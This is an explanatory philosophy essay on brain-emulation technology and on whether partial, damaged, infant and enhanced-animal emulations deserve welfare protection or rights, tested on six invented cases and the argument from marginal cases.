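# Graded protection for partial, damaged, infant and enhanced-animal brain emulations

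## What are these emulations, and what would a welfare code or a rights regime give them?

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a running computer model that copies a particular brain's structure closely enough to reproduce its workings. People who work on the idea usually aim for a sound emulation of a healthy adult human, but their work could also produce other kinds of beings. A partial emulation models only some regions of a brain. A damaged emulation models a whole human brain but works badly because of faults in preservation, scanning, modelling or later editing. An infant emulation comes from the scan of a baby's brain. An enhanced-animal emulation is an animal emulation that has been enlarged, edited or given human-derived parts, and so has abilities its species lacks.

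Law and custom limit the suffering of animals but let people keep, use and often kill them. They also forbid some treatment of human beings outright, however much others would gain by it. An emulation of a badly damaged person may be able to do less than a mouse, and an emulation of an enhanced pig may be able to do more than a toddler, so it is unclear which rules should cover such beings, or whether they need a scale of protection between the two. Philosophers dispute whether any computer program could feel anything. The question of protection matters to anyone who thinks a faithful emulation of a healthy adult might have feelings, because the same methods would produce these other emulations.

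### How to copy a brain

The publisher's notice *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model with essentially the same internal causal structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that it was gone.

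This also matters for protection, because an emulation's report that it is afraid is better evidence of fear, though still not proof, than the same report from the diary program. The emulation's report comes from a copy of the machinery that produces such reports in people. All the diary program's output shows is that the diarist wrote such things.

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the brain it copies, in structure, activity and behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from whether a model counts as an emulation at all, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons. A model can do well on one aspect of fidelity and badly on another, for example by having every connection in the right place but firing at the wrong rates.

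Ideally, researchers record the activity of an animal's neurons while it is alive, then use the recordings to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. In humans, such recordings come only from clinical settings and cover very small volumes of tissue, so a human emulation would have to rely heavily on what engineers can infer from the brain's structure.

The next step destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Scanning a single region can only produce a partial emulation, and scanning a baby's brain will produce an infant emulation. Damage can also arise at this stage, because later steps can at best guess at what was lost through poor preservation or a missing section.

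Software then follows each nerve fibre from section to section and rebuilds the cells in three dimensions. It sometimes fuses two neurons into one or breaks a fibre off halfway, so people check and correct the result. Errors they miss become faults in the emulation's wiring. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

A connectome alone is not enough to run an emulation. It records the number of contacts between any two neurons, but not how strongly each contact acts, how long the signal takes, or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to measure these, take them from the literature or guess, and a bad guess could leave a perfectly wired brain in something like a permanent seizure. Modellers also decide whether synapses, the contacts between neurons, can change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models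 on this, from networks that never change to networks that grow and prune their own connections. Without synaptic change, an adult emulation could not form lasting memories and an infant emulation could not grow up.

Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic. Software turns light, sound and touch into activity in the right sensory neurons, and turns the activity of other neurons into movement. Once an emulation runs, people can edit it. At this stage, or during modelling, someone could create an enhanced-animal emulation by enlarging part of an animal's brain or joining human-derived circuits to it. Editing can also damage a sound human emulation, or make a whole one partial by switching off regions. Because errors can enter at every step, the first attempts to emulate a healthy adult would probably produce damaged emulations, perhaps many, before a sound one.

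### Where the technology stands

As of early October 2026, no one has emulated a mammal. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. A 2024 project at Fudan University in China came closest to simulating a whole human brain. It ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, so the model copies almost nothing of that person's circuitry. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly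 16,000 cells.

The fruit fly is much further along. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a group at Berkeley led by Kristin Scott, with Philip Shiu as first author, turned it into a working model. The model is very simple. Each neuron adds up its inputs while some of the charge leaks away, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. All neurons have the same threshold and the same timing. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of contacts from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign where *j* inhibits, then the strength of the connection is

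*w*ᵢⱼ = *c* · *A*ᵢⱼ

where *c* is a single constant for the entire brain, which the group found by trial and error. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in a hungry fly that touches something sweet.

*Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions the group could test agreed with experiment. Those predictions all concerned two systems, taste and the grooming of the antennae, so the figure measures how well the model predicts a few circuits, not the fidelity of the whole fly. Press reports, including one in Futurism, gave an accuracy of 95 per cent. Троицкий вариант traces that number to later company announcements and could not find it in the scientific paper.

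The company was Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its head, walks on and eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented this as a copy of a biological brain making a body move. The engineers' own account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes an integration of parts that others had published. The brain was the 2024 model. The body, with 87 joints, came from a separate project, and so did the model of the visual system. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity of certain neurons running from the brain towards the body changes what the body does.

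The engineers had to invent most of what lies between brain and legs. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and Eon used a handful of them to control turning, speed and grooming. These neurons steer separate controllers that move the legs and had already been trained to imitate how real flies walk. The team set by hand how much a given burst of firing should turn the body. The engineers call the visual signals "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. Learning, hormones and hunger are largely missing. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour. The warning is justified, since another group soon made a virtual fly walk with a worm's wiring. By October the company had no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

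Newer maps fill part of the gap by including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the 2024 connectome left out. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes a map of the brain and nerve cord together, published in June 2026 by a team led from Harvard and Princeton. On 3 September Google Research announced another, of a male fly, with some 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had presented the map eleven months earlier, but the September release caught the public's attention. Programmers soon had the fly's connectome running the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported, and others had it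 play the rhythm game Beat Saber.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it was overtrained on one track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, so almost any wiring might have worked. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual flies are not conscious. The code supports the first conclusion well, but the second also requires a view about which processes give rise to experience.

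Eon, which raised $3.5 million in its seed round, is targeting the mouse next and would first need a map of its brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. A more recent estimate, published by Asimov Press, is about $100 million and five years. It assumes the use of a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the wiring, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI tool from Google that takes over much of the proofreading. This works out at roughly $1.40 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent work on larval zebrafish at about $100 per neuron, so the newer estimate assumes a seventyfold saving that no one has yet shown on a whole mammalian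 brain. The largest mouse volume mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and current projects aim for 2 to 3 per cent.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what a top graphics processor holds, and a processing speed that one such chip can already reach. So once a good map exists, many people could run it, as they now do with the fly's. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, written while the games were spreading, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) thinks the fly's connectome is unlikely to be sentient and does not want the experiments to stop. But he is uneasy at how little respect people show it, and asks what will happen when the connectome comes from a cat or a human baby.

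### Moral status, sentience and persons

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. If a careless colleague deletes a laboratory's expensive model, the laboratory has a grievance whether or not the model has moral status. If it does, the colleague may have wronged the model too.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Reacting to harm is not enough to make something sentient. For example, Eon's fly stops and grooms itself when virtual dust gathers on it, but this doesn't show whether the dust bothers it. Many philosophers think sentience is enough for some moral status, because a being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering.

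In philosophy, a person is a being with self-awareness and a grasp of its own future, whatever its species. In law, newborn babies and companies are persons too, though neither has a grasp of its own future. Most people who think about mice would call them sentient without calling them persons. No society with human rights limits those rights to persons in the philosophical sense and gives other sentient beings only a welfare code, because that would leave babies without rights.

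### What each regime would give

A welfare code limits suffering and requires care, but lets people use a being, and often kill it, for good enough reasons. Most animal-protection statutes are welfare codes. A rights regime forbids certain treatment of a being even when that treatment would benefit others. Two checklists describe what animal welfare involves. The Five Freedoms, which British farm-animal advisers drew up in the 1970s, are freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury and disease, and from fear and distress, together with the freedom to behave normally. The Five Domains, a later scheme from New Zealand, cover an animal's nutrition, surroundings, health and behaviour, and the mental state that these produce, so pleasures count as well as harms.

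| Matter | Welfare code | Rights regime |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | People may cause it for a good enough purpose, and must keep it to what the purpose needs | People may not inflict serious pain on one being for the good of others |
| Killing or deletion | Lawful for accepted reasons if painless | Forbidden except on narrow grounds |
| Use for others' benefit | Lawful within limits | Lawful only with consent, or at very low risk to those who cannot consent |
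| Consent | The owner or a licensing body decides | The being decides, or a guardian who must act in its interests |
| Who may complain | An inspector, a prosecutor or sometimes a charity | The being itself, or someone acting in its name |

These are pure types, and real law mixes them. Rights also have exceptions. For instance, doctors may stop treating a dying patient, but they have to justify it by the patient's own wishes or interests, not by the value of freeing the bed.

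The rules change a little when applied to software, because a modeller may be able to silence the circuits that carry pain more cleanly than anyone can in a living animal. A welfare code would presumably require this whenever the experiment didn't need the pain. A rights regime would also require a decision on whether anyone may run the experiment on this being at all.

The two regimes differ most over deletion. Death is final for an animal, but an operator can stop an emulation, store it and restart it, or run several copies at once. *Can software suffer?* lists Sandberg's open questions, including when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what it means to end one version while others keep running. These questions need not cause much trouble under a welfare code, because a stopped emulation feels nothing and a painless end breaks no rule. A rights regime has to specify whether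 storage counts as killing. If it does, somebody is obliged to keep paying for the computer time to run the emulation, possibly forever.

Consent is also a problem. An adult can agree to have their brain scanned after death, but it is doubtful whether that agreement covers what happens to the being that wakes up, especially if it is damaged. A baby cannot consent to anything. These problems hardly arise under a welfare code, because the licence replaces consent.

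### Six cases

We test the proposals on six invented emulations. For each, we assume that the engineering works as described, so that doubts about fidelity do not decide in advance what protection the emulation should get.

Case A emulates a patch of human visual cortex. It has no body, and it processes signals like those the patch would receive from the eyes. It is the closest of the six to existing work, since the mouse models already cover part of the visual cortex. It cannot act or report anything. If it has no moral status, its makers owe it nothing under either regime and may treat it like any other program.

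Case B is an emulation made from a scan of an adult human. Its memory and language are broken, and it shows distress but cannot explain what is wrong or what it wants. Under a welfare code, its makers could keep running it to find the fault, provided they kept its distress low, and delete it when they had learned enough. Under a rights regime, they could run it only for its own benefit, and someone outside the project would have to speak for it.

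Cases C and D both come from scans of newborn babies. In Case C the synapses cannot change, so it remains the newborn it was at the scan however long it runs. This defect is plausible because the 2024 fly model also has fixed synapses, and applying the same simple method to a newborn's connectome would produce something like Case C. In Case D the synapses can change, and with a body, care and enough running time it could grow up. The two might behave identically at first, and a rule based only on present abilities would treat them alike even though only Case D can develop.

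Case E is a faithful, unmodified emulation of an ordinary mouse. It is the baseline for the other cases. Someone who thinks that laboratory mice should be protected by a welfare code, and that a faithful copy keeps whatever makes a mouse matter morally, will want a welfare code for Case E.

Case F is the emulation of a pig that has some language and an enlarged frontal cortex, the region most involved in planning. It is the only one of the six that can already put a wish into words. If it objects to an experiment, a welfare code can treat the objection as a sign of distress and weigh it against the value of the results. Under a rights regime, the experiment stops if Case F understands enough of what it is refusing.

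## Does the argument from marginal cases apply to emulations?

Case B, the damaged copy of an adult, may be no more capable than Case E, the ordinary mouse. Both can show distress, and neither can explain what it wants. Many people would still hesitate longer before deleting Case B because it was copied from a human being. The argument from marginal cases challenges that kind of preference. On this view, if humans who lack advanced mental capacities have full moral status, then lacking those capacities is not a reason to deny that status to animals with similar abilities. Versions of the argument go back at least to Porphyry, a third-century philosopher who wrote against eating meat, and Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the modern version famous.

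### The argument, upwards and downwards

The argument can take this form:

1. If one being has a higher moral status than another, some morally relevant difference between them must explain it.
2. Some human beings have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals.
3. Apart from mental capacities, no difference between these humans and these animals is morally relevant.
4. So these humans have no higher moral status than these animals.
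5. These humans have rights.
6. So these animals have rights too.

The first four steps make up the conditional version, which leaves open whether anyone has rights. Tanner (2011), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, says its conclusion is that either both groups matter morally or neither does. The version that asserts rights adds the fifth step, which needs its own support. That support usually comes from the conviction that it would be monstrous to experiment on a baby or a disabled adult.

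A more modest conclusion doesn't need the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that if people may not kill or experiment on humans who lack self-consciousness, then lacking it cannot by itself justify experiments on animals, and something else would have to. Anyone who gives Case B rights and Case E a welfare code, although the two have the same abilities, has already accepted this conclusion.

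In his version of the argument, the philosopher R. G. Frey accepted that no feature guarantees every human life a greater value than every animal life, and he also thought that some experiments on animals were justified. He reluctantly concluded that the same reasoning could justify experiments on some severely impaired humans, though he counted side effects such as public outrage as reasons against doing them. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* says that either many humans deserve less consideration or sentience is enough for full respect, and it accepts the second option.

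Taking the argument in Frey's direction is a danger for emulations. A laboratory with a licence to run Case E could argue that Case B has no greater capacities and should come under the same licence. The side effects Frey mentioned would also be weaker, since few people would know about a program on a company's server, and it might have no relatives to protest.

The word "marginal" is disputed. Critics say it suggests that some people are barely human or stand at the edge of the moral community, an idea the argument's supporters want to reject. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, Oscar Horta (2014) prefers the term "species overlap". According to *Species Overlap*, Faunalytics' summary of his article, he considers several possible meanings of "marginal", such as having unusual abilities or unusual genes, and finds that none makes the word appropriate for a human being. "Species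 overlap" describes the premise the argument needs, that the range of human capacities overlaps with the range of animal ones.

The argument would fail without that overlap, as *Marginal Cases on Trial*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes. Critics have therefore looked for ways to minimize the overlap. They can say, for example, that very few humans have less mental life than a mouse, or that no test compares minds fairly across species. Emulation makes this harder, because an engineer could disable one human emulation step by step until it could do less than any mammal, producing as many overlapping cases as anyone wanted to run.

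### Membership of a rational kind

The main replies attack the third premise by naming something besides mental capacity that separates the humans from the animals. This has proved hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* surveys the existing accounts and finds none that gives full status to infants and cognitively impaired humans without also giving it to most animals.

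Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal research in the 1980s, replied that humans are the kind of being that can make and answer moral claims, and that someone who loses this ability, or never had it, still belongs to that kind. He therefore rejected testing humans individually for the capacity for moral judgement. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also extends moral protection to beings of a kind that can normally weigh reasons, and he considers being born to human parents a strong reason to give a being the same status as other humans. The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan compared an impaired human to a broken chair, which is still a chair even though it is no good for sitting on.

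The best objection comes from James Rachels. If individuals should be treated according to what is normal for their species, then a chimpanzee that somehow learned to read and write should not go to university, because reading is not normal for chimpanzees. That seems unfair, because admission should depend on the chimpanzee's own abilities. But if its own abilities count in its favour, a defender of the kind reply has to explain why an impaired human's abilities don't count against them. There may be a reason for the asymmetry, but membership of the kind doesn't provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports a similar complaint, that theories that simply add "being human" to the grounds for moral status may only restate the question of why humans should get status from their species when other animals need certain mental capacities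 to have it.

It is also unclear what kind an emulation belongs to. It has no cells or genome, and nobody gave birth to it, so it does not clearly belong to any species. Suppose Case B's kind is "emulations of adult humans", and what is normal for a kind is what most of its members are like. If most early emulations are damaged, the typical member might be as badly off as Case B for years, and the reply would not raise Case B's status. Its status would then rise as engineers elsewhere improved their methods, even though Case B itself had not changed, which is hard to believe.

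Machan's chair analogy works better, since an emulation is also an artefact. A broken chair is still a chair because someone made it to be sat on. Case B's makers set out to copy a person, so Case B is defective, while Case E is not. But the makers' purpose is a poor basis for rights. Another laboratory might deliberately build the same program, with the same faults, to study dementia. That program would work as intended, yet it would feel whatever Case B feels.

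Scanlon's point about birth doesn't settle the matter either. Case B's makers copied it from someone who had human parents, and the dispute is about whether copying can give it the same moral status as birth would.

### The genetic basis for moral agency

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2008) tries to give rights to all human beings without favouring their species. He proposes that a being qualifies if it has the genes from which moral agency, the capacity to act on judgements of right and wrong, develops, and if those genes are active and working together. The being need not have moral agency or even the potential for it. Most infants born without the greater part of their brains would probably qualify, because something disrupted their development but left the relevant genes in place. An animal with such genes would also qualify, so the criterion is neutral between species.

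Grau (2010) reports in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* that Liao doesn't think the basis has to be genetic, and accepts that a machine with something "functionally similar" would also have rights. So an emulation can also qualify, even though it has no genome.

Grau's main objection uses the story of Betsy, a girl whose genetic disorder leaves her conscious but permanently unable to become a moral agent. Doctors first tell her parents that she has the genes for moral agency, but that damage elsewhere stops those genes from having their usual effect. Betsy therefore has rights on Liao's account. The doctors later discover that they had mixed up two children's results and that Betsy is missing one of the relevant genes. The account no longer gives her rights, although she is the same child with the same prospects. Liao offers only a sufficient condition for rights, so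 he could add another ground that covers Betsy, but Grau points out that it would have to do so without making the genetic one redundant.

In Grau's other example, someone equips a lawnmower with hardware and software that are functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency, and damage then permanently stops them from working. The lawnmower will never feel or decide anything, but on Liao's account it would have rights and take priority over a great ape and even over Betsy. Grau thinks people value the basis for moral agency because of what it normally produces. If so, there is little reason to protect it when it can produce nothing. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, denies that these objections undermine his account and criticises Grau's own defence of favouring humans.

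Cases like Betsy's would be routine engineering problems for emulations. Genes direct the growth of a brain, whereas the scan of an adult records a brain that has already grown. If Case B has anything like Liao's basis, it must be the wiring that supported moral agency in the person scanned. Suppose the scan is perfect but a modeller has chosen the wrong constant for the strength of the connections. The wiring is all there, but the wrong constant prevents it from working. If technicians had instead lost several sections of the frontal lobe, part of the basis would be missing. The two emulations might be equally confused and equally distressed, yet which of them had rights would depend on the type of fault. A laboratory could use that distinction to decide which emulation to repair first, but it seems a bad way to decide which one it may delete.

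### Could it have been a person?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that most people who favour humans care about persons, in the philosophical sense, rather than species. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of one of his lectures, gives his example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody considers less important for it. To cover humans who are not persons, Kagan adds that a being can have a higher status because it *could have been* a person. He calls this view modal personism, where "modal" refers to possibility and necessity. A man whose brain injury in infancy left him with the mind of a dog could have been a person, but a dog could not, so on this view the man's interests count for more. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's later book, notes that status on Kagan's account depends on the individual's own features rather than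 group membership.

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, questions whether an unrealised possibility of being a person matters morally. DeGrazia compares it to a kicker in American football missing an easy goal. The fans may reasonably regret the miss more than a hopeless attempt, but the team still gets no points. DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without the parts of the brain that support consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If an individual could not have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so modal personism gives only the first a higher status. Neither infant will ever feel anything, and DeGrazia finds the difference in status implausible. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that anyone can give a reason for the view that goes beyond intuition.

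In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan questions which beings modal personism covers. Kagan's stated definition covers beings that could have been persons but can no longer become persons. This excludes a healthy newborn, so an infant born without most of its brain might have a higher status than the newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. If Kagan also included beings that may yet become persons, a late foetus would seem to count for more than a severely impaired adult with similar capacities, because the foetus is closer to being a person. Ordinary dogs would also qualify as potential persons if scientists could insert genes that made a dog's brain grow for several years until the dog was a person.

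McMahan also doubts that many of the humans Kagan wants to protect could have been persons. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious being, so none of us existed before our brains could support consciousness. In most cases of severe impairment, the human organism lost the physical basis for personhood before that point. If McMahan is right, these impaired individuals could never have become persons, although the same organism might have developed into a different person.

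For Case B, this makes the date of the damage important. If a scanning fault was there from the emulation's first moment, then on McMahan's view it may never have had the chance to be a person. If careless editing damaged it after it had run well for a year, it had been a person and stopped being one. But Case B might be the same individual as the adult whose brain was scanned, in which case it was a person for decades. Philosophers disagree about whether any copy can be the same individual as its original, and the possibility of running two copies at once makes that claim harder to defend. Case B's status would therefore depend on a dispute about personal identity that is unlikely to be settled soon.

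Kagan's official definition excludes Case B if the laboratory has kept a good scan and can correct the fault, because Case B can then still become a person. Destroying the scan would make the definition include it. Nobody should want a rule that lets a laboratory raise an emulation's status by making it impossible to repair. The broader definition avoids this problem but also includes Case E, because someone with the right tools could gradually enlarge the mouse's cortex. DeGrazia argues that such a change need not replace one individual with another, just as a newborn remains the same individual while growing up.

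Kagan suggests that being a possible person comes in degrees, which may help here. Repairing Case B would restore its own structure as the scan recorded it, while making Case E a person would require large additions from elsewhere. McMahan has considered a similar distinction between potential that lies within a being and potential that depends on outside help. He thinks the difference is only one of degree and so is unlikely to solve the problem. A difference of degree could justify repairing Case B before considering whether to enhance Case E, but it is a much less convincing reason to forbid deleting Case B while permitting the deletion of Case E.

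### Human relationships

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, denies that a person's moral status depends only on their psychological capacities, considered apart from their relationships. Her daughter is somebody's child, and Kittay thinks this relationship places obligations on strangers too, who must recognise that every human being is some mother's child. Cora Diamond goes further and rejects the search for a property that confers moral status. In her view, "human being" is more than a biological label, and people learn what it means through practices such as naming babies, holding funerals and not eating the dead, which they follow without first checking whether someone has the right capacities.

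This reply fits how people treat relatives with dementia better than the other replies do. But Horta argues that the overlap between species extends to relationships as well as capacities. A disabled child whom everyone has abandoned may have fewer human ties than a family's dog. Kittay can answer that even an abandoned child had a mother. That answer relies on a fact about birth rather than a living relationship, so it is less clear why a stranger should care about it more than about the dog's suffering.

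Some philosophers look for a compromise. Grau defends a "sensible speciesism" that he thinks can accept many of McMahan's arguments for judging individuals by their own features while agreeing with Diamond that humanity matters. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* proposes that Kittay may be right about humans with severe cognitive disabilities, and McMahan about animals with relatively high abilities. Applying that division to Case B would require first deciding whether Case B is human, which the division does not help to settle.

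Suppose the widow of the man whose brain became Case B talks to it every evening, and it grows calmer when it hears her. Kittay's approach seems to give it strong protection, but much less to an emulation with the same wiring and distress that was scanned from an anonymous brain bank donor and has no visitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses accounts on which some beings have full status only "by courtesy" or "by proxy", and the widow's emulation might qualify. But that protection would depend on her concern, so it may end when she dies.

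The practices Diamond describes are more durable than one widow's affection, but people have not yet developed any for emulations. The early signs are not encouraging, since programmers used the fruit fly's connectome to play Doom when it became available. Families might hold naming ceremonies for emulations, or companies might sell them by the hour, and children would learn something different from each practice about what an emulation is. Such practices can show how seriously a society takes a being, but they do little to justify its choices, because a society that treated its emulations badly would have practices that fit that treatment.

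### Does an origin in a human brain make a difference?

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) start from the same principle as the argument from marginal cases. If one being deserves a particular degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them. They argue that some possible artificial beings would not differ from humans in any relevant respect, and so would deserve similar consideration. They turn the principle into the Difference Test, which requires anyone who gives one kind of being a higher status to identify the difference that justifies it or face the suspicion of bias.

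Their standard of comparison is an ordinary human being, and they deliberately set marginal cases aside, so the argument bears most directly on a sound emulation of a healthy adult. They also mention a weaker version that substitutes mammals for humans, which would support giving Case E whatever protection a living mouse deserves. Applying the argument to Case B requires a comparison with a living patient who has the same broken memory and language and the same distress. Such a patient has rights in every country that recognises human rights, so a laboratory that wants to give Case B only a welfare code must name a relevant difference between the two.

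The material of its body is a poor candidate for a morally relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so silicon matters only if it changes what a being can think or feel, or how it relates to others. They support this with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's brain with artificial parts that contribute exactly the same to the person's psychology. No single replacement seems to remove any rights, so the person should end with the same rights they started with. The experiment assumes that consciousness survives the replacement. Someone who denies that software can be conscious will reject that assumption, but will also deny Case E a welfare code for the same reason.

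The possibility of making copies is a better candidate. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if one being splits into five and someone kills one of them ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a unique being. Deleting one of several recent copies of Case B might therefore be less serious. But causing any of them pain would be no less serious, and the argument gives no reason to value Case B less when only one copy exists.

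Comparing Case B with Case E tests whether originating in a human brain is itself a relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society discovering that some of its members were built from raw materials as infants and have no human ancestors. They think it would be cruel to demote these people because of the discovery. If learning that a being has no human origin should not lower its status, it is hard to see why learning that it has one should raise it. Suppose an engineer edited a mouse emulation until it was an exact duplicate of Case B, with the same capacities and feelings, and the same people cared for both. A rule that let the laboratory delete the duplicate but not Case B could be based only on their different histories.

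Schwitzgebel and Garza, however, allow that a being's past psychological properties may count, as with a person who has suffered a brain injury. If the scanned adult's past is Case B's own past, then Case B has lost a human life that Case E never had. They also count social relationships, and they argue that people who create a being with human-like capacities owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and its characteristics. They accept that a being's material should not affect its status, but because of this responsibility they hesitate to say the same of how it came into existence. The makers' responsibility applies to both cases, since engineers also made Case E, but it could favour Case B if causing its damage created a duty to repair it.

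The origin of an emulation's wiring is also evidence about its mind. Case B's wiring comes from a brain that once supported language, plans and the fear of death, so its distress may involve more than its behaviour shows. There is no similar reason to suspect that Case E understands the future in ways its behaviour doesn't show. This difference passes the Difference Test because it concerns what Case B may be able to think and feel. But if tests showed that the damage had left Case B with only the kind of distress a mouse can have, the origin of its wiring would no longer be a reason to suspect anything more.

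Another difference is that the adult who agreed to the scan for Case B may have set conditions, for example that no one should run a copy that was in distress and beyond repair. If it is possible to wrong the dead, a laboratory that ignores those conditions wrongs the donor, even if Case B matters no more than a mouse. No mouse set such conditions, so there is a reason to regulate Case B more strictly by law than Case E. That reason concerns consent and does not support the idea that the same pain matters less in the mouse.

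## Can moral status come in degrees?

Many people think that the same pain matters less in a mouse than in a human, and often explain this by saying that moral status comes in degrees. On that view, emulations would fall on a sliding scale, with Case A near the bottom, Case F near the top and the others in between. But "sliding scale" covers three separate claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

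### Interests, weights and protections

The least controversial claim is that beings have different interests. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, compare a healthy adult human with a healthy cat. An early death deprives both of something, but it normally harms the human more, because the human also loses projects and relationships and has closer psychological ties to the future that is lost. Permanently confining both to a house also harms the human more. So anyone forced to choose should confine or kill the cat. The cat has less at stake, but its interests still count in full, so this choice doesn't imply that it has a lower moral status.

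A further claim is that equal interests count for different amounts depending on whose they are. Someone who accepts this thinks a cat's pain matters less than a human's, even if both feel exactly the same pain for the same time, with the same after-effects. According to *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, most plausible theories of welfare imply that animals differ in how well or badly their lives can go, but this leaves open whether their moral status also differs.

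A scale can also mean that people owe different beings different kinds of protection. People may not torture a cat, but they may take it to the vet without its consent. A competent adult, however, can refuse even a painless procedure that would help many others. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, calls differences in amount "weight-based" gradation and differences in kind "content-based" gradation.

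Cases B and E can illustrate all of this with some invented numbers. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a method for silencing pain circuits, and the test itself hurts. It can run one session on Case B, the damaged copy of an adult, or three sessions on separate copies of Case E, the ordinary mouse. Every session causes the same pain, *p* = 10. If *w* is the weight that a being's status gives to its pain, the moral cost of a session is

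cost = *w* · *p*

| Weights | One session on Case B | Three sessions on Case E | Less bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: both 1 | 10 | 30 | Case B |
| By present capacities: both 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Case B |
| Extra for Case B's human past: 0.5 and 0.1 | 5 | 3 | Case E |

Discounting harm by capacity gives Case B no more protection than the mice, because their capacities are similar. Case B gets more protection only if something besides its present capacities raises its weight, as on Kagan's view that it matters whether a being could have been a person. Even then, five sessions on mice count as much as one on Case B, so if sparing Case B takes six sessions on mice, the laboratory should hurt Case B instead.

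A difference in interests can change the answer even when the weights are equal. If Case B remembers the session and dreads the next one, and the mice do not, the dread might add 25 to Case B's side. The total is then 35 for Case B and 30 for the mice, so the laboratory should use the mice. Anyone who adds the dread and also gives Case B a higher weight for its memory and foresight risks counting the same difference twice.

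If Case B has an absolute right not to suffer for the benefit of others, the laboratory may not run the session on it, however many mice the session would spare. No finite weight can give Case B this protection, because enough mice would outweigh it.

### Equal status

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018), Kagan uses "unitarianism" for the view that there is only one moral status, which people and animals share. Unitarians can disagree about what that status involves. The utilitarian Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives a mouse's pain the same weight as an equal human pain. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, point out that some animals can suffer and enjoy more than some severely impaired humans can, and that Singer's principle then puts those animals' interests first. A laboratory that followed Singer would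 use the top row of the table, after adding any harm, such as dread, that the pain score leaves out.

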